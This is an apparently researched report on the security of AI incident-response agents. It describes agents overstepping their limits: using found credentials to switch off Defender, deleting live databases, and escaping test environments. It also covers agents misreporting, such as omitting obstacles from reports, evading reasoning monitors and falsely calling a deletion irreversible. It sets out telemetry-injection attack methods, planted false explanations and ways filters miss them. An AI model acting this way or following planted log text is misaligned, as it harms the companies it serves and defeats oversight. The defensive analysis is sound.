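A company that has to accept the bank's position can still try to recover its money from the responder's vendor. Much then depends on their contract, including whether it gives the company access to the agent's logs. At an industry event in October 2026, Amazon Pay's technology chief, Nirav Kamdar, proposed that the customer would bear losses from a badly specified mandate, and the regulated company behind the agent could bear losses when the agent goes outside it (Lukka, *BFSI Summit*, 2026). This is an executive's view, not settled law. *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents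 Are on Their Side* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that six large banks, including Bank of America and NatWest, complained in September that the allocation of liability was unclear.

### Separation of duties

Finance departments have long split the work of making a payment among several people, so that no dishonest or mistaken employee can complete one alone. For instance, one person enters a supplier's bank details and another approves the payment. Mondaq's *Who Said 'Buy'?* warns that companies may have to redesign such controls for agents, because the controls were designed for a human to click "approve".

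A responder is most dangerous when it can both declare a payment fraudulent and redirect it. Suppose it concludes that a thief has changed a supplier's bank details, and replaces them with details from an email. If a thief wrote that email, the responder has carried out the fraud it was trying to prevent. If it could only place a hold, the same mistake would have delayed the payment.

Giving the second duty to another AI agent helps only if that agent uses different evidence from the first. The second check should use something an intruder in the mailbox can't alter, such as the bank details in a separate supplier register or a call to the phone number in the original contract.

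The company could therefore let the responder hold the $80,000 payment at 02:10 without asking anyone. Releasing it, changing the payee and raising the responder's own limits would need credentials the responder doesn't have. The finance employee shouldn't release it either, because the thief may still be using the employee's account.

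## How attackers mislead a responder with false evidence

A responder can misread accurate records, as it did with the employee in the hotel. An attacker can also mislead it by planting text or events in the logs it reads, which is called telemetry injection.

### Records the attacker helps to write

When someone requests a page that doesn't exist, a web server usually logs the address they asked for, the page they came from and a description of their browser. The visitor supplies all three and can replace them with any text. The same is true of the username in a failed login. Engineers log these details because they help explain what went wrong.

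Attackers can also plant text in cloud logs. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which describes a system that investigates intrusions with the help of decoy resources, notes that whoever uploads a file to cloud storage chooses its name. If the provider logs that name accurately, every program that reads the logs also reads the attacker's text. Decoys add to the problem because they are meant to attract attackers, and some let attackers write whatever they like.

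A conventional detection rule that counts failed logins is hard to mislead with text, because it only compares and counts usernames. A language model, however, receives the log entry and its own instructions as one stream of text and has to identify which parts are evidence. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that the attacker doesn't need a separate request to exploit this, because the request that attacks the website can also carry the text meant for the model.

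### Planted instructions and false explanations

Attackers can plant an instruction telling the agent to do something other than its task, such as ignoring its earlier orders. A false explanation instead leaves the task unchanged and gives a believable cause for a fault, along with a repair that would weaken the system. The agent adopts both because its task is to find a cause and a repair.

Pandey and Bhujang tested several kinds of planted text on GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, using 120 artificial log entries of attacks in each test. Orders to ignore previous instructions never made the model label an attack harmless. Text presented as coming from a security administrator made it mislabel 68% of the attacks as harmless. Text that imitated the end of the log, followed by a verdict, corrupted 96% of the model's summaries. Most of the corrupted summaries left the attack out or played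 it down, which is harder for a supervisor to notice than an attack labeled harmless.

Simple defences reduced the attacks' average success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%. Both averages include two kinds of text that almost always failed, so they understate the danger from the other kinds. False claims of authority misled the model about 33% of the time, even when it could answer only with a fixed label. A closed action list, which restricts the model to a fixed set of permitted actions, would share this weakness. It limits what a deceived model can do, but the model can still choose the wrong action from the list.

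### An attack from outside

The most detailed study of false explanations is by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*. "AIOps" refers to the use of AI to run IT systems, and the agents in the study diagnose and repair faults in online services. The attacker is an outsider with no special privileges, who can't edit the logs and doesn't know which model the company uses or whether a person approves its repairs. In outline, the attack has four stages:

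1. The attacker studies the public side of the service and picks a repair that would make it less secure.
2. The attacker causes errors in the service, so that its logs record a false explanation recommending that repair.
3. The errors raise an alert, which activates the agent. If the agent runs on a schedule, the attacker waits.
4. The agent reads the explanation and proposes or makes the repair, and the attacker exploits the new weakness.

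The same errors can contain the false explanation and set off the alert, so the attacker influences what the agent reads and when.

Pasquini and colleagues ran the attack on three demonstration applications with two agent designs, ReAct and Flash, and two OpenAI models. The harmful repairs were adding an untrusted source of software, returning to a version with a known security hole, and weakening a security setting. They tried each of the 36 combinations five times, and the attack succeeded in about 90% of the 180 trials.

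| Setting | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Social network | 97% |
| Online shop | 92% |
| Hotel booking site | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% |
| ReAct agent | 91% |
| Flash agent | 89% |

The hotel site was the hardest target because outsiders could influence only its records of web addresses, and address encoding garbled the planted text. The attack needs little planted text. At the online shop, it left only about five or six tainted entries per 100 requests.

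The delivery method alone doesn't explain the attacks' success. Pasquini and colleagues replaced the false explanations with ten standard planted instructions, and none worked, even in the configuration that was easiest to attack. In more than half of those runs, the agent recognised the text as malicious.

The 90% figure counts a trial as a success if the agent came up with the attacker's repair, whether or not any system suffered. Another model, o4-mini, judged the trials, though a manual check of 20 runs found no errors. The applications had no real fault, so the agent had few other explanations to consider apart from the flood of errors itself. In a genuine failure, there would also be a true cause to find. In a smaller test without any alert, where the agent looked for problems on its own schedule, the attack succeeded in 11 of 15 runs.

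### Do newer models resist?

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 date from 2024 and 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the study on the leading models of late 2026. A 2026 survey, *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, still relies on the original results.

The closest later test, *LogJack* (Shah, 2026), placed harmful commands in realistic cloud logs and asked eight models to investigate and fix problems. Most of the planted text resembled ordinary repair advice. Each model faced each of the 32 attacks five times, and the test software intercepted any commands before they could do harm. Shah also gave the models harmless logs for comparison.

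| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran any dangerous command | Ran a dangerous command after harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

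Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command word for word, but the planted text still seems to have affected it. It ran dangerous commands of its own in 19.4% of the attack trials and in none of the 50 trials with harmless logs. Opus 4.6 ran such commands about as often with harmless logs as with attacks, which suggests that much of its risky behaviour was unrelated to the attacks.

Recognising an attack didn't always prevent harm either. Opus flagged the planted text in 80% of trials and Sonnet in 72%. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised one planted command as suspicious, removed the obviously malicious part and then tried to run the rest, which would have changed a live setting. Telling the models to report their findings without fixing anything worked much better. With that instruction, Llama still ran the planted command in 30% of trials, but every other model did so in fewer than 2%.

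Shah's results aren't directly comparable with the 90%, because he put the text straight into the logs and counted commands rather than proposed repairs. But they suggest that the choice of model matters a lot. *LivePI* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, found that the channel matters too. Attacks by email succeeded in 2 to 20% of cases, depending on the model, but attacks through a group chat worked on every model. A responder that takes requests from a chat channel or a ticket system may therefore be easier to mislead through those than through its logs.

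### Why filters and reviewers can miss it

Companies can buy filters that scan a model's input for planted instructions. Pasquini and colleagues tested three filters on every line the agent received. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed all the false explanations, and DataSentinel, a research system, caught 15%. None flagged a clean line. In Shah's tests, Prompt Shields caught one attack in 32 and Google's Model Armor caught none. Both filters detected the same text once he removed the log formatting around it. Shah reported the problem to Google, which replied that its reward programme didn't cover ways around its safety filters.

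These filters mostly look for text written to give a model orders. A false explanation reads like an engineer's note, so a filter strict enough to block it might also block genuine notes.

Human approval is another possible defence, but the attack is designed with it in mind, using repairs that an engineer might propose. The agents also made these repairs more convincing. In one run, the agent looked up the exact version of the company's web server and named it as the cause of the fault. The attacker hadn't supplied the version number, and a reviewer who checked it would have found it correct.

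Pasquini and colleagues didn't test human reviewers, so their study can't show how many would have approved the repairs, although people tend to accept plausible proposals. A reviewer who opened the original log entry would have a better chance of catching the attack than one who saw only the agent's summary, because the planted text often looked out of place in the log. For example, repair advice might appear in the middle of an error message about an unknown user.

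### Removing the attacker's text

Pasquini and colleagues propose a defence called AIOpsShield. Before the agent reads the telemetry, AIOpsShield removes everything an outsider could have written, without trying to judge whether it is malicious.

Before deploying the agent, the company runs a harmless version of the attack on its own application, with a unique marker in place of the false explanation. It then searches the telemetry for the marker. An outsider can write to any part of the telemetry where the marker appears. A language model helps produce a template for each kind of entry, showing which parts are fixed and which come from users.

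When the agent later requests logs, AIOpsShield replaces the users' text with labels such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one username had 50 failed logins. Staff can still access the original logs.

The three applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates. With AIOpsShield in place, none of the repeated attacks succeeded. The defence also did little damage to the agent's ordinary work. On 12 fault-finding tasks, each tried three times, the agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without it and 17 with it.

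AIOpsShield depends on finding every place where an outsider can write. The company has an advantage over the attacker because it can read its own source code. However, an update to the application may add a new kind of log entry that no template covers, and some entries may have too little structure for a template. AIOpsShield also doesn't protect against an attacker who reaches the agent another way, for example through a malicious tool.

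AIOpsShield would be harder to use with a security responder. It works partly because an agent repairing a misconfigured server rarely needs to know what users typed, but in an attack that text is often the evidence. A hostile database command in a web request shows what the intruder was trying to do, and replacing it with a label would hide that from the responder. Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to work on AI systems in SOCs, but they tested the defence only on operational faults such as a wrong network port. A company could run conventional detection rules on the original text and give the responder only the type of attack detected. This would keep the attacker's words from the responder, but also any evidence the rules missed.

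### False events and missing ones

Removing text doesn't help when the attacker fakes an event. *HunterAgent* (2026) tested the effect of false network connections on an agent that reconstructs an intruder's path from several kinds of records. When these connections made up 5% of a machine's daily network records, the agent's precision fell from 90.4% to 81.7%, so the share of its findings that were wrong roughly doubled. Comparing the network records with other sources partly offset the effect.

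When the attacker kept 30% of program-start records out of the log, the share of the true path that the agent found fell from 81.5% to 65.7%. This tampering requires more access than sending requests to a public website, but an intruder who already controls a machine may well have that access.

A responder can partly protect itself by considering who could have written each piece of evidence. At 02:10 the thief controls what the finance employee's stolen session does, but probably can't change the location that security software on the employee's laptop reports. Similarly, Bilal and colleagues say an agent may use tickets and written procedures as leads but should confirm them with independent evidence before proposing a change. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tests part of this by checking whether an agent that manages networks refrains from acting when the only authorisation for a change appears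 in untrusted text.

### Turning the defence on its owner

An attacker can also provoke a harmful response with real evidence. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a SANS Institute paper published in May, gives this technique its name. The attacker sets off high-confidence detections so that the automatic defence disables the company's own access.

Enriquez tested this on Microsoft Defender, and all 18 simulated users lost their accounts. Every detection could have been correct. Microsoft's claim of 99% precision is little reassurance, because this attacker wants Defender to detect a real attack. According to CSO Online, Enriquez argues that threshold-based containment doesn't consistently account for its effect on the whole system. He calls for safeguards based on an account's privileges and for system-level limits.

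The attacker in this small test was already active in several accounts. The result would be more worrying if the attacker had used only a few of the 18 accounts rather than all of them, but the number is unclear from the published summaries. The real incident Enriquez describes, from 2025, was ordinary phishing, not an attempt to provoke Defender.

Johannes Ullrich, dean of research at the SANS Institute, told CSO Online that automatic containment matters most to companies with too few security staff, but that they have to tune it carefully. If they leave it unconfigured, he said, attackers can delay the response by disrupting administrators' accounts. This seems a more realistic aim than shutting down a whole company, since an attacker stealing data needs the network to keep running and the administrators to stay away.

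Microsoft told CSO Online that customers should leave automatic attack disruption on. A spokesperson said that opting out "materially increases risk", particularly in attacks with several stages, where even a few extra minutes can be costly. Microsoft recommends these settings instead:

- Keep the feature enabled by default.
- Adjust the level of automation for each group of devices.
- Exclude particular users, devices or addresses where the business needs it.
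- Make targeted changes like these rather than opting out completely.

Microsoft's own documentation discourages exclusions, however, and attack disruption still acts without approval at the "semi" automation level.

The case for leaving the feature on is nevertheless fairly strong. Microsoft (2026) reports that the feature contains more than 81,000 compromised accounts a month. This is the company's own figure, but even a much smaller number would outweigh an attack shown in one laboratory. Excluding every administrator would also be a mistake, because intruders want those accounts most. A reasonable compromise is to exclude one or two emergency accounts that nobody uses day to day, store their credentials offline and raise an alert whenever anyone logs in to them.

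Attackers exploited automatic defences long before AI. Many companies lock an account after several wrong passwords, so anyone who knows a username can lock out its owner. HotHardware's *Rejected By Microsoft, 3 Defender Zero-Days Are Now Actively Exploited* reported that in April 2026 attackers gained control of Windows machines through a flaw in how Defender handled certain malicious files.

### Every response action is a possible target

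A company usually chooses a responder's actions by asking which ones would stop an attack. Telemetry injection and Enriquez's test are reasons to also ask who would benefit if each action ran at the wrong moment.

| Response action | What an attacker could gain by triggering it |
|---|---|
| Isolate a machine | An important server goes offline |
| Disable an account | The people who would respond can't log in |
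| Block an address | A customer or supplier loses access |
| Add servers | The company pays a large bill |
| Switch to a copy in another region | Staff work with out-of-date records |
| Return to older software | A known security hole reopens |
| Hold a payment | A supplier delays a shipment |

Suppose the thief in the 02:10 incident has altered a supplier's bank details and wants the payment to go through. The finance employee is most likely to notice the change, so a responder that disables the employee's account may help the thief unless it also holds the payment.

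*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) uses a filter to stop planted text and a separate check to stop actions an attacker has provoked. A company needs both, because a filter for planted text will not catch an attack like the one Enriquez simulated.

An attacker also changes what an error rate means. Ordinary mistakes depend on the alerts that happen to arrive, but an attacker can keep trying until one works. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

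$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

In Shah's test, Claude Opus 4.6 ran planted commands 8.8% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 60% chance of getting at least one command run. Sonnet 4.6 ran none in 160 trials, but the 95% confidence interval extends to 2.3%. At that rate, 30 attempts would give the attacker an even chance.

Real attempts aren't independent. A model that rejects a piece of text once will probably reject it again, which makes repetition less useful, but an attacker can learn which wording works and use only that. Opus flagged four in five of the attacks, so an attacker who tried ten times would probably also set off several warnings. Those warnings help only if a person sees them before the responder acts on the attempt that succeeds.

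## When a responder goes beyond its task

A responder can also do harm when its evidence is accurate and nobody is trying to deceive it. It may use means the company never authorised to pursue a goal the company shares, such as stopping the thief at 02:10. It might misjudge the limits of its authority, work around an obstacle, or use a password it happened to find.

### Mistaken scope, persistence and found credentials

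A responder is mistaken about scope if it treats an unauthorized action as authorized or underestimates what the action will affect. If the company has told it to "contain" a compromised account, it may interpret that to include the supplier payment. A clearer instruction could prevent this.

Persistence is harder to correct with instructions. Suppose the responder tries to isolate the finance employee's laptop and fails because an administrator has exempted that machine. The responder could report the failure, but it could also delete the exemption or shut down the network switch that serves the whole floor.

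The responder may also come across credentials, such as a saved login for the company's bank on the disk it copied. If it uses that login to hold the payment, the hold is unauthorised even if it saves the company $80,000. The company had limited the responder's own role, but that limit doesn't restrict what the responder can do with somebody else's login.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models mistook the scope of their task and gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. All four happened during tests of hacking ability built by the same partner. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the open internet. It was also running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models.

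Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the four incidents. A later scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. This is some evidence that such cases are rare, though only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed enough sign of internet access to get a closer review.

Anthropic says in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that it began searching after OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026. Several OpenAI models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, then reached the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Claude did not have to break through a barrier as OpenAI's models did, because the misconfiguration had already left the way open.

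### Irregular's simulated company

In March 2026, Irregular, a security lab that works with OpenAI and Anthropic, published *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, which tested whether agents would go beyond their tasks during routine office work. The lab built a network with real servers and applications for a fictional company, MegaCorp.

One agent looked after a Windows backup server and downloaded files that employees requested through Slack, an office chat program. In the test, an attacker who had got into Slack asked for a file that was malware. Irregular describes one run in detail:

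1. The agent tried to download the file, and Windows Defender blocked it.
2. The agent tried to switch off Defender's real-time monitoring, but its account lacked the permission.
3. It read other files in its tools folder and found an administrator's password in a script that had nothing to do with downloads.
4. It used the password to switch off the monitoring, then downloaded the malware.

The attacker chose the file, but nobody told the agent to disable anything. According to Irregular, the agent was likely in most cases to stop at the first block because it took the block as a sign that the download violated security policy.

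The agent's standing instructions probably contributed. They described download tasks as "highly urgent and important" and included the line "Don't accept errors for any reason". Irregular says developers often write lines like these because they help agents finish more tasks.

In another test, an ordinary user asked for information from a restricted page in the company wiki. An analyst agent was denied access and apologised to the lead agent, whose instructions included "Do not take no for an answer!" The lead agent kept pressing, and in one run it falsely claimed that the board was furious. The analyst agent then found a secret key in the wiki software's source code, used it to pose as an administrator and fetched the page. In a responder that divides its work between several agents, one agent could similarly pressure another into bypassing access controls.

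The remaining test involved two agents that wrote social media posts. A malicious user asked them to publish a system's login details. They usually refused, but in some runs one agent persuaded the other to comply, and together they disguised the password to get it past a filter on outgoing posts.

Irregular doesn't publish the number of runs or the share in which the agents misbehaved, so the experiment shows only that this behaviour can happen. Irregular doesn't identify the models, though the Irish Examiner's *'Exploit every vulnerability'* reports that they came from Google, X, OpenAI and Anthropic. It also reports no comparison with calmer instructions, so it's unclear how much of the behaviour the prompts caused.

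The simulated company, MegaCorp, was easier to break into than Irregular suggests. Irregular argues that MegaCorp did everything right by conventional standards, but the backup agent could read an administrator's password in plain text, which Irregular itself calls a common bad practice. Many real companies make the same mistake. Without that password, the agent in the detailed run might have got no further than a failed attempt to switch off Defender.

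Irregular cites two cases from outside the laboratory. According to a Reddit post, a coding agent trying to stop a web server in February 2026 met an authentication barrier and found another route to full control of the machine. In the other case, a model collected login tokens from its environment, including one it had identified as another user's.

Data from the security company Sophos shows that such behaviour can be hard to recognise on ordinary machines. AI agents triggered rules against credential theft more than any other kind of blocking rule. The most common of these rules detects programs that decrypt login data saved in a browser. An agent may do that for an innocent reason, such as using a website where its user is already logged in. A responder investigating the alert has to distinguish such legitimate use from theft, and its own searches could set off the same rules.

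### Deletions in live systems

The best-known production incidents involve coding agents rather than security responders. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who was building an application on the coding platform Replit, wrote on X that Replit's agent had deleted his live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes without his permission. This "code freeze" was only an instruction, so the agent could still write to the database. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and recovered it.

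The facts are more disputed in the case of Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. The Financial Times reported in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* that engineers had let Kiro make changes to an AWS system in December 2025. According to four people familiar with the matter, Kiro decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", and customers could not use the system for 13 hours. Two people must normally approve Kiro's changes, but Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* reports that Kiro had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected.

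Amazon published a rebuttal saying the cause was a misconfigured role, which could have led to the same problem with any developer tool or manual action. The disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows AWS customers what they are spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon said it received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false".

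Amazon's rebuttal cites a misconfigured role, which explains why Kiro could delete the environment but doesn't account for the reported decision to do so. An ordinary script with the same role would have deleted the environment only if someone had written that step into it.

The fullest first-hand account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Crane writes that on 24 April 2026 the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When it encountered a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send one deletion request. Nine seconds later the live database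 was gone, and apparently its backups were too.

This incident combines all three ways of going beyond a task. The credential mismatch was the obstacle, the token was a found credential, and the agent wrongly assumed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. The evidence for that assumption is the agent's "confession", in which it wrote that it had guessed. This is weaker evidence than Crane suggests, because a language model can give a plausible explanation of its past behaviour whether or not that explanation is true. The token and the deletion request are firmer evidence.

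Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could delete data. He wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted at all. Railway disputes this in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, where Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed but concedes that Railway's process didn't make the right choice obvious. Users already had 48 hours to undo a deletion made in Railway's dashboard, but the older API that the agent used deleted the volume immediately.

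When Crane wrote his account, PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, and he was helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data from disaster backups it keeps elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* shows Crane's 27 April announcement of the recovery.

| Incident | Authority the agent held | Missing safeguard | Recovery | Who or what got the blame |
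|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Write access to the live database | Separate test and live databases | Lemkin restored an earlier version | Replit's chief executive said the deletion should never have been possible |
| Kiro | Its operator's permissions | Mandatory peer review for production access | 13 hours, according to the Financial Times | The newspaper's sources pointed to Kiro's decision, and Amazon to the access settings |
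| PocketOS | A token for the whole Railway account | A delay or confirmation before deletion | Railway restored the data about three days later | Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and Railway pointed to the broad token and the old interface |

After each incident, the company that ran the platform changed what an agent could do there. Replit separated its databases, Amazon required peer review, and Railway extended the 48-hour delay to its API. These changes make sense whoever was to blame, because a company can restrict a model's permissions even though it can't correct the model's judgement.

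The incidents can't show how often a security responder would make such a mistake, since the agents were writing software and the cases became public because the damage was unusual. The access problem still applies to responders, because a cloud provider will carry out a valid request from one just as Railway did. A responder could also wrongly report an action as irreversible, as Lemkin's agent did, which may discourage staff from trying to reverse it.

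### What developers measure

AI developers publish some measurements in system cards, their reports on the testing of new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) states that the GPT-5.6 models have a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended.

One of OpenAI's tests measures whether a model can work without overwriting a user's changes and data. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5. The smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, scored 0.81 and 0.73. If the score is the share of cases passed, Sol overwrote something in 17% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 12%. The comparison may be slightly unfair to Sol, because OpenAI used to give its models extra instructions to be careful and trained GPT-5.6 to work without them. Sol and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.44 when they also had to complete the task correctly.

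OpenAI also simulated how Sol would behave as a coding agent inside the company. It cut off real staff sessions partway and had Sol and GPT-5.5 continue each one from the same point with simulated tools. A monitor graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 is an action that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting cloud data without approval. Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI has not observed Sol at level 4, where the action is part of a broader misaligned plan.

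In two sessions during real use at OpenAI, Sol went beyond what its user had asked for. In one, a user authorised it to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking and ran a destructive clean-up on those. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might be lost. In the other session, a job couldn't read its cloud files. Sol searched hidden stores of credentials and copied access tokens to another machine, although the user had asked only that it keep the job running.

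OpenAI says the absolute rates remain low. A low rate may still be too high for a SOC that handles thousands of alerts. If a responder overstepped on one alert in 10,000 (a hypothetical rate), a company with 3,000 alerts a day would have about two cases a week.

OpenAI found that the problem can be worse when a model's instructions emphasise persistence, which supports Irregular's suspicion about prompts. OpenAI also reports that planned deletions appear more openly in Sol's reasoning than they did in GPT-5.5's, so a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch them more easily.

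That advantage may not last. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's November 2026 system card for its newer models. The newer models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests of agents' work, but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning. An analyst who supervises a responder needs to know about obstacles because the responder may have got around the ones it left out.

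Anthropic's newest results look better. In its Siren test, also from November, Claude models did routine tasks in deliberately weakened environments where they could reach useful but forbidden resources. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 misused them in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, while Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models did so in 0.6 to 1.6%. These aren't rates for everyday use, and the models ran without the safeguards of the released products, but the drop suggests that developers can reduce the behaviour considerably from one version to the next.

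### Why security work raises the risk

A coding agent usually has to find a powerful credential before it can do serious damage, but a responder already has some, because its job requires permission to isolate machines and disable accounts across the company. It also reads the places where passwords turn up, such as attackers' scripts, copied disks and the memory of compromised machines, and it would miss much of the evidence if it avoided looking at credentials.

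Incident response is also urgent. An engineer who wants a responder to beat a 29-minute breakout time might well write in its instructions that every incident is critical and that containment must succeed. Irregular gave its backup agent much the same instructions, but in incident response those claims are largely true.

A rule against killing programs or deleting files would have helped PocketOS, but a responder may need to do both to stop ransomware. A monitor therefore has to check whether the responder had the authority to take that action on that target, not just what type of action it was.

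During an attack, a responder often can't tell from an error message why it has been blocked. If a server refuses its login, an intruder may have changed the password, or an administrator may have deliberately kept the responder out. Forcing a way in may be justified in the first case, but in the second it bypasses a control the company put in place.

Security teams may also want models that refuse less, because they need help with work that resembles an attack. OpenAI plans to reserve its most sensitive cyber capabilities for trusted defenders. Refusals ended most of the runs in Irregular's social media test, so a model with weaker refusals might stop less often when it meets a barrier. Nobody appears to have tested this on a responder.

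In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs of a hacking challenge. The agents used OpenAI and Anthropic models and acted on the open internet. According to Scientific American, an agent powered by Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the behaviour. The result doesn't show how often incident responders would act this way, because a hacking challenge rewards getting past barriers and responders should be instructed to show restraint.

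Better models don't necessarily reduce the danger, because companies may supervise them less. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, explains why the best-aligned model Anthropic had released could also pose its greatest alignment-related risk. A more capable model can do more damage when it oversteps, uses methods that people find harder to check, and gives them less reason to keep checking. For example, a company might let a responder act alone because it has closed thousands of alerts correctly.

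A company can lower the risk by telling the responder to report a refused action rather than treat it as an error to fix. Explicit rules reduced attempts to overstep in Anthropic's Siren test. But other agents violated Lemkin's explicit code freeze and the safety rules PocketOS had written into its project. Instructions therefore can't replace limits on the responder's credentials.

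## Technical limits on what a responder can do

A company can put ordinary software between the responder's decision and the systems it would change. Suppose that at 02:10 the responder decides to disable the finance employee's account. In a fully layered design, nine steps follow:

1. *Input filter.* Before the model reads the logs, a filter looks for planted instructions. The company may also have removed text that outsiders wrote.
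2. *Closed action list.* The model picks "disable account" from a fixed list and can't write a command of its own.
3. *Argument check.* Software confirms that the target is a well-formed account name.
4. *Policy check.* Deterministic software compares the action with the company's rules, then allows it, refuses it or sends it to a person.
5. *Short-lived credential.* A separate service issues a credential that can disable this one account and soon expires.
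6. *Cap.* A counter confirms that the responder hasn't already disabled too many accounts.
7. *Execution.* A program other than the model sends the request.
8. *Verification.* The program checks whether the change took effect.
9. *Undo.* The program has saved the account's earlier state so that staff can restore it.

The systems that researchers have tested each cover only some of these steps.

### Filtering the input and restricting the output

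Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues built and tested the first three layers in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*. Their responder uses a 14-billion-parameter model and can choose from six actions: block an address, kill a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, or run a script built from a stored template. The model supplies only the action and its target. Software checks that the action is on the list and that the target has the right format, builds the command, and then scans it for forbidden programs and for characters that could add a second command.

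Restricting a responder to a fixed list of actions keeps an attacker from using planted text to make it run arbitrary commands. The listed actions can still do harm, because a deleted file can't be restored without a copy and a script does whatever its author wrote.

The filter consists of extra calls to the same model. In one call, the model judges whether the log text describes an attack or contains orders for the model. In another, it checks its own answer for personal data and network details. Koutidis and colleagues tested the filter on 1,000 ordinary log lines and 200 hostile inputs. They took the hostile inputs from public collections of jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model break its rules), wrapped them to look like log entries, and disguised 50 of them further, for instance with look-alike letters.

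| Set-up | Hostile inputs detected | False alarms | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 25.0% | 0% | 0.31 s |
| Full filter | 94.5% | 0.1% | 14.14 s |
| Full filter plus fixed rules for known disguises | 95.0% | 0.1% | 14.11 s |
| Small model first, full filter only for what it flags | 58.0% | 0% | 0.18 s |

The delay is long because an input that passes needs three model calls in a row. Fourteen seconds is short compared with a 29-minute breakout time, but Koutidis and colleagues consider it too slow for decisions that hold up a login. The false-alarm rate is based on a single log line, so the true rate could easily be several times higher. Each false alarm also hides a genuine log entry from the responder.

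More importantly, the 94.5% applies to jailbreaks, which give the model orders. It can't be assumed to hold for false explanations like those Pasquini and colleagues planted, which are a greater threat to a responder.

Koutidis and colleagues then staged three attacks against a live system, which raised 54 alerts and led the responder to propose 41 actions.

| Attack | Alerts | Proposed actions | What the responder got wrong |
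|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | 26 | 36 | Nothing: it blocked the attacker's address each time |
| Remote control through a command shell | 14 | 1 | It chose to kill a process but took the target from the wrong field |
| Misuse of a valid account | 14 | 4 | It blocked the attacker's address and never disabled the account |

The system dispatched none of the 41 actions, but only because Koutidis and colleagues had set it to wait for manual approval. The argument check would have rejected the action with the badly chosen process target. The four address blocks would have passed every check, since blocking is on the list of permitted actions and the address was well formed. Koutidis and colleagues count this as containment of the model's error because the model stayed within that list, but the thief could still have logged in again from another address.

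The responder did well when the attacker's address appeared in the logs. In the other two attacks, none of its five actions was the right action on the right target. This is a tiny sample from a small model, but it shows that a closed list does little to improve the quality of the choice.

### Permitted actions against the wrong target

The list of permitted actions includes "disable account" whether the account belongs to the finance employee or to the payroll system. The argument check can't catch a wrong choice of account, because the wrong account also has a valid name. Security Boulevard's *Agentic AI in the SOC* gives the example of an agent that correctly notices suspicious activity on an administrator's identity and disables it, but the identity turns out to be a service account that a revenue-critical system depends on.

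*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) proposes a stricter test, that every target must appear in the logs the agent read. In its design, each agent comes with a manifest, a file listing the actions it may request and the fields its final report must contain. Software acts only on a valid final report.

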